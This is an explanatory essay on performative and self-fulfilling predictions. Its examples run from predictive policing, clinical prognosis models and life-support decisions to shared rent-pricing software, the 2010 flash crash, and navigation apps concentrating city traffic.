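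Field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map marked with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm placed the boxes on some days, chosen at random, and a crime analyst placed them on the others. The officers did not know who or what had placed them. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

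Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes' locations. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasting, since the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions, and in the third they were lower with the algorithm, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent. Recorded crime is an imperfect measure here, though, because officers who spend time in a box may record more crime there.

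The trial was only a limited test of the feedback loop in the urn model. It compared software with analysts, so it could not detect a bias that both shared. It counted arrests but not stops or searches. It was also unsuitable for finding a slow feedback loop because it switched between the two methods daily. A crime that police recorded on an algorithm day entered the history available for both kinds of map, so a distortion that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison. The Markup adds that the research came from PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

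The type of crime also limits how far the trial's findings apply to Oakland. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Extra patrols may even reduce such reports by deterring thieves, and so prevent some of the crimes the algorithm predicted. Evidence for this deterrence is mixed. In the trial, reported crime fell by 7.4 per cent at average patrol time with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show a difference between the two. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a randomised trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so records of them depend much more on patrols. Brantingham and colleagues accept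 that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

Dropping the software would not necessarily end the loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops with both predictive software and hot spots policing, the older practice of sending patrols to places with many past crimes. The software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run might have reversed the ranking. In some versions of the simulation, the excess patrols went to mainly White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. These results are still from simulations, and measuring runaway patrols in practice would require years of records from a working police department, with patrol hours and an independent measure of crime.

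### An accurate model that harms patients

Hospitals usually know whether their patients survived, but they have no record of how the same patients would have fared under a different treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains how a prediction model can cause harm that these records don't reveal. Its example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours are predicted to live longer, so they keep the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

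Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| Patients | Survivors when all received radiotherapy | Survivors under the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 (still treated) |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model appears to improve. Researchers commonly judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with the worse prediction now do much worse.

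van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this holds generally in a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a treatment that never does harm. If a hospital that used to treat everyone stops treating the group with the lower predicted survival, the AUC cannot fall. It makes no difference how well the model performed on the historical data.

A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and a hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful cancer model and might abandon the helpful heart model.

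Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, reveals the harm at first. The cancer model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated before and after it starts to guide treatment, either no group's treatment changed or the change had no effect on outcomes. Continued perfect calibration is therefore a sign that the model was useless for deciding whom to treat.

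Updating a model whose performance has drifted, as researchers often recommend, can erase this warning. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new records, the prediction for fast-growing tumours drops to 20 per cent, which is now correct. The centre continues to withhold treatment, and the model is performatively stable. The new records include nobody with a fast-growing tumour who received radiotherapy, so they don't show that another twenty patients could have lived. The centre can still discover this if it has kept the old records and compares survival as well as accuracy.

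Doctors do use predictions in the way the imaginary cancer centre does. van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The score may not have harmed anyone, because if the treatment is futile for those patients, withholding it spares them the side effects without depriving them of any benefit.

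### Withdrawing life support

The gap in the records is hardest to fill when the action taken on a prediction ends the patient's life. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, a fictional 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. Death counts as a poor outcome, so the prognosis comes true whether or not Hans could have recovered. The decision may have been reasonable, and everyone involved may have understood that it would settle the outcome, but if the prognosis was wrong, the doctors cannot learn from the mistake.

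Among the hospital patients studied in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury came after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

Patients who stay on life support provide a partial check. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had at most a moderate disability. Of these 33, 29 had been tested for pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week, and 5 had lacked them, which doctors treat as an unfavourable sign. By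 the second week, only 1 of the 33 still lacked them.

Combining tests gave better results. No patient with two or more unfavourable markers within fourteen days recovered well. But the rule was tested on at most 33 good recoveries, so seeing no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports a similar check on patients whom doctors kept alive despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery.

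The patients in these groups were not a random sample. Doctors and families may have continued treatment because they saw grounds for hope, or for reasons unrelated to the tests, such as the patient's wishes. Goetze and colleagues therefore examined 39 patients whose life support had been withdrawn early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, and did not resemble those of the patients who recovered. This makes it less likely that many of the 39 would have recovered, but the argument relies on the markers whose reliability is in question.

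Waiting before acting on a prediction can allow some records that contradict it to appear. Under the protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors are not to withdraw life support on neurological grounds alone during the first 72 hours. Most patients who will recover well regain consciousness within three or four days, so a patient who wakes in that time can prove an early prognosis wrong.

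### When an error can still come to light

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions produce "errors without error signals". A bad forecast usually fails, which prompts someone to look for the fault, but if it brings about its own success, nobody is prompted to look. As Merton warned, the apparent success can also increase people's trust in the source of the forecast.

In one illustration, police captains all receive hotspot forecasts from the same software, which a bug has made random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look accurate. Captain Rotation uses the forecasts only to share out difficult shifts, without changing how heavily any area is patrolled. Her hotspots have no more crime than other places, so she starts to suspect the software. Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the hotspots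 to spare them stress, and also finds that the forecasts fail.

The argument is convincing that Captain Deployment would not notice the hotspots were random by comparing the number of crimes recorded in them with the number elsewhere. But she could find out by dividing each number by patrol hours, because random hotspots would yield about as many crimes per hour as anywhere else. This calculation uses the same idea as the correction for the urn, and departments can collect the data for it. During the Los Angeles trial, officers used their car computers to log when they entered and left each box. The calculation would mislead her only if officers also searched harder during each hour in a hotspot, which King and Mertens think they might.

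Better measurement solves the captain's problem because crime happens whether or not an officer records it. A health survey or a victim survey can cover the streets that police leave out, just as an independent examiner could detect a teacher's generous marking. Better measurement would not help the cancer centre, because its survival figures are already complete and correct. To find the error, the centre needs data on patients with fast-growing tumours who did receive radiotherapy, from its own old records or from another hospital that kept treating such patients.

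King and Mertens concede that a control group, in which nobody acts on the prediction, can expose a self-fulfilling forecast, but they worry that organisations often need to act before anyone can run such a study. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen care-givers and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. This is feasible for many treatment decisions, and randomisation is also useful well beyond medicine. Such a trial is much harder to justify when the decision is whether to withdraw life support, so the evidence there has to come mainly from patients whose doctors or families decided to wait.

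## Several predictors acting on one system

The planning office, the police department and the cancer centre each had the only forecast that mattered, but most systems have several forecasters. Rival banks score the same applicants, navigation services send drivers down the same roads, and trading firms forecast the same prices. Each operator's model changes the data the others learn from, so the system may never stabilise even if every operator tests its own model and finds nothing wrong.

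### The reflexivity matrix

A single predictor is certain to settle when its feedback factor ρ is below 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend this test to several operators who all retrain at the same time. They record the operators' influence on one another in a table called the reflexivity matrix, Γ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is the furthest that operator i's best model can move when operator j's model moves by one unit. It equals aᵢⱼ/μᵢ, where aᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how much a one-unit change in j's model alters the slope of i's loss, and μᵢ is the curvature of that loss. The diagonal entries, such as Γ₁₁, give each operator's influence on itself.

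The spectral radius of Γ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. For a matrix without negative entries, it is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of errors can grow in each round. If it is below 1, exactly one set of models is stable for every predictor, and retraining approaches that set from any starting point.

Suppose two banks lend in the same town. Each has a self-influence of 0.5 and a cross-influence of 0.6 on the other:

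| | Bank 1's model moves by 1 | Bank 2's model moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1's best model moves by up to | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bank 2's best model moves by up to | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If one bank kept its model fixed, the other's error would halve each round, and its model would settle. If both banks retrain, starting one unit too high, each bank's next model may be off by 0.5 because of its own influence and by another 0.6 because of the other bank's, for a total of 1.1. After ten rounds, the error could be 2.6. The pair is not guaranteed to settle because the matrix of these influences has a spectral radius of 1.1, which is above 1.

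The pair might still settle, because the matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction. If each bank's next model follows both current models, errors grow by a factor of 1.1 each round and keep the same direction. If each moves against both current models, errors grow by the same factor but reverse direction every round. But if each bank follows its own model, while bank 1 follows bank 2 and bank 2 moves against bank 1, the combined error shrinks to 0.78 of its size each round. All three pairs have the same matrix. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore warn that failing the test does not by itself show that a pair is unstable.

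Their negative result is narrower than their positive one. For any spectral radius slightly above 1, they construct a system in which losses mount steadily whatever learning methods the operators use. The world can be in one of two states that require very different models, and the data are too noisy for the operators to tell quickly which state it is in, even if they share everything they observe. But the proof covers only a limited number of rounds, five when the spectral radius is 1.1.

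The matrix also shows why it matters who influences whom. For two operators, each with a self-influence of 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 + √(ab), where a and b are the two cross-influences. A national bank might move a small lender's best model by 2 units while the small lender has no effect on the bank. One cross-influence is then zero, so the spectral radius stays at 0.5. The small lender's error could still rise from 1 to 2.5 before dying away.

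Adding operators can remove the guarantee even if nobody changes a model. Suppose every lender has a self-influence of 0.5 and a cross-influence of 0.05 on each of the others, and these values stay the same as more lenders join. With ten lenders, the spectral radius is 0.95, and with twelve it is 1.05. A regulator who examined each lender separately would find all twelve identical and apparently safe.

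Mahrous and Di Pietro say that the matrix's entries are difficult to estimate for an actual market. Each entry concerns what would have happened to one operator if another had deployed a different model, and an outside shock can affect both operators at once. They leave testing whether estimated values predict instability to future work. Until someone does that, regulators can use the matrix to understand how a group of sound predictors could fail, but not to identify which groups will.

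### From stability to chaos

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied what can happen beyond the point where predictors settle. In their model, several predictors forecast the same outcome. Their forecasts are partly self-defeating because the more weight the predictors give to a feature, the less that feature predicts afterward. Piliouras and Yu suggest hedge funds as an example, with each fund's capital determining its influence on prices.

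In the simulation, each predictor gives weight p to one feature and 1 − p to the other, and p = 0.7 is both stable and optimal however strong the predictors' total influence L is. All the predictors start from the same weight and learn at the same rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, each round multiplies a small deviation from 0.7 by 1 − 0.21(1 + L). With eight predictors that each have an influence of 1, this factor is −0.89, so they overshoot 0.7 by a little less each round and settle there. With nine, the factor is −1.1, so they overshoot by a little more each round.

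At L = 14, the weights start at 0.20, move to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and keep jumping. Piliouras and Yu proved that such systems can become chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that a rule with no randomness produces paths that repeatedly come close together and separate again. For any fixed learning rate, enough total influence leads to chaos. They also proved that, under some technical conditions, slow enough learning leads to the stable point.

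Their theorem also applies to a single predictor with enough influence, so chaos can arise without crowding. The proof assumes identical predictors that move in step, and a more varied group might behave differently. Farina and Perdomo's stability result for mixtures of models does not rule out such jumps, because a mixture can be stable on average while the models in use change sharply from day to day.

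### Accurate forecasts of failure

A chaotic system fails to settle, but a system can also settle into a bad equilibrium, where forecasts match outcomes and the records show no need for change. In an oscillation, forecasts keep missing because everyone reacts to the last outcome and overshoots. In a cascade, a single disturbance spreads from part to part and grows until something interrupts it or no parts are left to affect. Escaping a bad equilibrium takes a push large enough to reach a different one, whereas slower reactions can calm an oscillation and a timely pause can stop a cascade.

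*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily accurate forecasting can lead to a bad equilibrium. Its model has one predictor, but the people it forecasts depend on one another. Suppose at least ten of 20 households must contribute to build a flood wall. A contribution costs a fifth of a household's wealth, and without the wall every household has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A forecaster announces which households will contribute, and everybody believes it. A household then contributes only if it expects exactly nine others to do so, because only then does its contribution determine whether the wall is built.

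If the forecast names ten households, each of them sees that it is needed and pays, while the other ten see that they are not and keep their money. The forecast comes true, the wall goes up, and average wealth is 90 per cent of the original. If the forecast names nobody, nobody pays and the forecast again comes true, but expected wealth is only 60 per cent of the original.

Retraining nearly always leads to the worse result, in which no wall is built. If the forecast is 11 or more contributors, every household thinks it can stay out, and if it is eight or fewer, every household thinks the wall is hopeless. After a forecast of nine, the 11 households not predicted to contribute do so, but the next forecast then predicts that those 11 will contribute, and nobody pays. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 20, retraining therefore ends with no wall 20 times out of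 21. Góis and colleagues proved that in a group where everyone's fate is linked, the probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the group grows.

This arithmetic would not apply to people who distrusted the forecast or contributed out of duty. In simulations of 20-person networks, Góis and colleagues relaxed the assumption of complete trust, so that people stopped believing a forecaster that was often wrong. Predictors trained for accuracy still led to very little cooperation unless the required share of contributors was low. Predictors trained to help groups succeed did better, but their forecasts were less accurate.

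### Rents set with shared software

Many American landlords use software that recommends a rent for each apartment, and the leading supplier is RealPage. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Higher rents alone would not prove collusion, because good software might help a landlord notice rising demand sooner.

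Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 to distinguish responsiveness to the market from coordination among landlords. In the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used pricing software charged less than comparable landlords without it and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The lower rents in the recession are strong evidence that the software made landlords more responsive to the market, since landlords who were only coordinating would have no reason to cut rents faster than others.

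The evidence of coordination comes from comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas better information alone should have moved both in the same direction. Use of the main rival product nearby made no significant difference. Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how renters choose between buildings, and tested whether landlords priced as if maximising their own profit or the joint profit of all users of the same product. The joint-profit model fitted better for both products before RealPage bought the rival in December 2017. The test was inconclusive for the combined company afterwards.

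They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million homes. Their paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although those figures imply $1.26 billion. In slides from the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put the monthly figure at $53. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was $70, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by a housing advocacy group. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and all the estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition.

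No court has decided whether the landlords colluded. The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025, which a judge approved in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms published by the Justice Department, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competing users.

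The renters' case ended in October 2026, when a court approved settlements worth $359,925,000. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The estimated markup was $25 a month for 4.2 million homes, so the settlements equal about three and a half months of it, although they cover leases over seven years.

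### Cars that charge when power is cheap

Electricity companies often charge less for power at night to move demand away from the early evening. The lower rate reflects a forecast that few people will be using power overnight. Owners of electric cars can set a timer to start charging when the lower rate begins, and if enough of them do, the forecast becomes wrong.

*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with this kind of tariff. The tariff moved charging out of the expensive hours, but so many cars then charged at once that they created new and larger "shadow peaks". Such peaks strain local equipment and force companies to replace it sooner. When a central system scheduled the charging instead, it spread out the load, and the owners tolerated this well.

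Under a fixed tariff, the peak returns at the same hour each night, so the experiment measured synchronisation rather than a full oscillation. Prices that follow demand could turn synchronisation into oscillation. Suppose 1,000 cars can charge at 1 a.m. or 3 a.m., and every charging app picks whichever hour was cheaper the night before. If all the cars charge at 1 a.m. tonight, that hour becomes expensive, so they all charge at 3 a.m. tomorrow and move back the next night. Each app's choice is reasonable given last night's prices, but every car ends up charging in the more crowded hour. If the apps moved only 100 cars a night towards the cheaper hour, the cars would be evenly split after five nights.

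Partial adjustment does not stabilize every kind of feedback. If each of the two banks moves only halfway towards its newly fitted model, errors that alternated in direction and were multiplied by −1.1 each round are multiplied by −0.05 instead, so the oscillation almost disappears at once. Errors that grew in the same direction by a factor of 1.1 still grow by a factor of 1.05, so the banks continue to drift, but more slowly.

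Larger swings of this kind in power markets remain hypothetical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding among automated energy traders in a set of constructed scenarios for a future electricity grid.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

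At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. As they traded contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of trading, but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

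High volume made the market look healthy even though few traders wanted to keep what they bought. Orders to buy E-Minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to rise.

By then the disturbance had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved so sharply, and some firms withdrew from the market. Sell orders then met "stub quotes", which are offers at absurd prices that traders post only because they are required to post a price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from prices moments before, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

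The selling program could not have become dangerous without other traders. It sold 9 per cent of recent volume, so its own sale of 100 contracts would lead it to sell only nine more. For this feedback alone to sustain its selling, each contract would have to change hands at least 12 times within the minute. The program also accounted for less than half of the net selling by investors up to 2:45, with about 35,000 contracts out of more than 80,000. The British trader Navinder Sarao may also have contributed to the crash. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with manipulating the market through orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. No participant designed a program to produce the crash.

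### Coordination by a known party

None of the three cases clearly passes all four tests for performative lock-in.

| Case | Did it change behaviour? | Did the change feed back? | Was it hard to leave? | Did nobody choose the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rent software | Yes | Yes, through lease data | Unknown | Disputed |
| Night-time charging | Yes | Not under a fixed tariff | No, central scheduling prevented it | Yes |
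| Flash crash | Yes | Yes, within seconds | No, it reversed within the hour | Yes |

The flash crash and the charging peaks are emergent dysfunction without lock-in. The rent software comes closest to lock-in, but its effects may not have been emergent. One company supplied the recommendations, had the landlords' private data, and designed the features that the government challenged. If it aligned the landlords' prices on purpose, this was a cartel that worked well for the landlords and harmed renters by design.

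Calder-Wang and Kim's findings give the objection some support. They found signs of coordination among users of the same product but not between users of rival products, which suggests that the shared supplier mattered. Prices that maximise joint profit are also hard to sustain, because any one landlord could usually gain by undercutting the others and filling empty flats. Features that discouraged price cuts would help explain why the landlords did not undercut each other.

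But the finding does not establish intent. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and say they cannot explain how the coordination arose. Their test also compared only two accounts of how landlords behave. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that pooled information can change rents even when every landlord is still competing, and proposes a method for identifying rents too high for information sharing alone to explain. A landlord could also have bought the software for its market forecasts without knowing or caring how many nearby landlords had done the same.

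The law does not fully settle who is responsible either. McQuade (2025) argues that existing American antitrust law does not deal adequately with the RealPage arrangement and that legislators need to target its critical features directly. Still, the case had a defendant that a court could order to change its software. Independent pricing programs would be harder to deal with. Calder-Wang and Kim describe a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which found that prices rose after stations adopted algorithmic pricing in markets with two competing stations, but not in markets with only one. If the competing stations used separate software, each could truthfully say that its program had set only its own price.

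The federal settlement may help decide between the two accounts of the rent case. Under it, landlords can keep using RealPage's software, but without their competitors' current private data. If the markup disappears in areas where many landlords use the software, the shared data and the disputed features were probably responsible. If the markup remains, landlords may have settled into high rents that no longer depend on RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, too early to show which has happened.

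## Route recommendations and city traffic

Over six months, Google altered some of the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten American cities and measured the result. The experiment did not test what happens as more drivers follow an app, but researchers have studied this with simulations.

The loop starts when phones running a navigation app send their positions to the provider, which works out how fast traffic is moving on each stretch of road. A driver half an hour away from a bridge needs to know how busy it will be when they arrive, so Google Maps combines live data from its users with historical data, some of it from governments, as Wang (2026) explains in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*. The app adds up the predicted times along the possible routes and usually recommends the quickest. Drivers who follow the advice slow traffic on the roads they join and ease it on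 the ones they avoid, and their phones send back data on the new speeds.

Each provider receives live data only from its own users. According to *Your navigation app is making traffic unmanageable*, an app with few users in an area may fall back on historical speeds there. It could then keep sending drivers to a road that a rival's users have already filled.

If an app sent every driver to the same quiet road at once, traffic could swing between roads, just as the charging cars swung between hours. But drivers set off at different times and providers keep updating their figures, so a quiet road can fill gradually until it is no faster than the alternatives. The forecast that it would be quiet is then wrong because drivers acted on it, and traffic has reached a kind of balance.

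### Fast for each driver, slow for all

In 1952 the British transport researcher John Glen Wardrop set out two principles for how traffic might divide between routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker, so no driver can gain by switching. Under the second, the average journey time of all drivers is as short as possible. The two usually produce different traffic patterns, because drivers choose routes to reduce their own delay and ignore the delay they cause to others. An app that finds each driver the quickest route pushes traffic towards the first pattern.

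The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's journey longer for this reason. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Drivers split evenly, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every journey takes 65.

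The council then opens a short link, which takes almost no time to cross, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. At first this route takes only 40 minutes, so more drivers switch, until all 4,000 have done so. Each narrow road then takes 40 minutes, and every journey takes 80. Nobody goes back to a wide road, because that journey would take 85 minutes.

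An app can have the same effect as adding the link. Suppose the link has always existed, but only app users know about it and everyone else splits evenly between the two old routes.

| Share of drivers using the app | App users' journey (minutes) | Other drivers' journey (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
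| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

App users are always faster than other drivers, so everyone has a reason to install the app. Yet the average journey is shortest when one driver in eight has it, and once more than a quarter do, the average journey is longer than it would be without the app. If half of drivers had it, a researcher who compared the two groups would find that app users save 15 minutes, although the app has added two and a half minutes to the average journey.

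The average of 64.7 minutes is the lowest possible on this road network, so it satisfies Wardrop's second principle. To keep it there, 3,500 drivers would have to accept journeys of 67.5 minutes while 500 others took 45. A toll could achieve this. On a narrow road with n cars, one more car adds a hundredth of a minute to each of n journeys, delaying other drivers by n/100 minutes in total. If drivers paid a toll equivalent to that delay on each narrow road, time and tolls together would be equivalent to 90 minutes on every route, and nobody would want to switch.

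New York's congestion charge is a much rougher version, since drivers pay $9 to enter the central business district during the day, whichever roads they use. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, found that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. Speeds also rose outside the zone, particularly on roads drivers often use to reach it.

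### Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated rising use of navigation apps on the road networks of three Italian cities. They used GPS records from private cars to estimate morning-peak trips, then obtained recommended routes for those trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom's service.

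Cornacchia and colleagues randomly assigned each simulated car to a treatment group, which followed the service's route, or a control group, which chose its own route using approximate knowledge of the roads. They raised the treatment group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points and ran the simulation ten times at each step. They recorded carbon dioxide emissions and "route diversity", the number of road segments that at least one car used.

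| City | Change in route diversity at full adoption | Emissions per car in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | −11.8% to −14.3% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | −3.8% to −6.9% | Down 19–22% at full adoption with Google and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% with Mapbox and Bing |
| Rome | −9.7% to −14.3% | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the service; at higher adoption, four of the six services pushed emissions above the level without an app |

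The largest increase in Rome was 9.1 per cent, with Bing Maps. In light traffic the services mostly reduced emissions at every level of adoption, although Google Maps raised them by 2.4 per cent in Rome when every car used it. Heavy use of the apps also shifted emissions between roads. Motorways and other high-capacity roads make up about 6 per cent of the three networks, but their share of Florence's emissions rose from 18 per cent with no adoption to 36 per cent with full adoption.

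Cornacchia and colleagues then simulated a grid of identical streets. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle of the grid and emissions stopped falling. Concentrating cars on fewer streets therefore does the most harm where it makes streams obstruct each other. This may explain why the cities differed. In Florence the apps moved cars onto a main road that had been only moderately busy, whereas in Rome they added cars to roads that were already full.

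TomTom's "eco" setting, which accounts for fuel use, produced the same pattern as the others, because the cleanest route for one car can become dirty when thousands take it. According to the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, Google Maps has a similar limitation because its default mode minimises each driver's own emissions instead of the total.

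The size of these effects depends on how people would drive without an app, which the simulation assumed rather than observed. To choose a route for a control car, the simulator multiplied the expected time on each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, then picked the fastest route. A one-minute street could count as nearly five minutes. Replacing cars that scatter at random with cars that follow similar advice will almost inevitably reduce the number of roads in use. The results were consistent when the upper limit was 3 or 7, but a comparison with the routes of real drivers who use no app would be more convincing.

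The simulated apps also based their routes on typical traffic conditions. A live service could reroute some drivers when a main road jammed, so it might concentrate traffic less.

A more favourable simulation by Google, set in Salt Lake City, found that Google Maps users saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. Users whom the app diverted from their original route saved 12.5 and 3.4 per cent. These figures conflict with the Italian ones less than they seem to, because they describe the benefit to users, who do better than other drivers in the Braess example even when the app slows the town down. They also date from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier, and the Italian simulations mostly found benefits in light traffic too. The Google researchers expected larger savings as congestion returned, but the results for Rome suggest that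 this depends on how many drivers follow the app.

The best level of adoption varies between models. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports that traffic flowed better when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers followed live routing. A city can't simply copy such a figure, because even within Rome the adoption level with the lowest emissions ranged from 20 per cent for Bing Maps to 70 per cent for TomTom's eco setting.

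### Google's experiment in ten cities

A field test of navigation that gives new routes to half the drivers and compares them with the rest is unreliable, because both groups share the roads. If the new routes relieve a jam, the comparison group also moves faster, and the difference between the groups understates the benefit. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, a "switchback" experiment, which repeatedly switches all drivers between the old system and the new one.

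Google used this design in an experiment it published in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. *The power of collaboration*, by Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026), describes the experiment. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments with recurring congestion. On treatment days, the routing algorithm treated these segments as slower than they were, so it favoured other routes that took about as long and used similar types of road. On control days, it worked as usual. The change affected fewer than 2 per cent of the trips Google observed.

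Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 per cent, and fuel consumption per unit of distance fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. Across all the roads that lost or gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent overall and 0.5 per cent in the morning and afternoon peaks. An SFGate report, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), gives a 0.7 per cent reduction in travel times, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip. The effect was largest where the researchers targeted highways. In Los Angeles, for example, speeds on the targeted highways rose by about 4.6 per cent.

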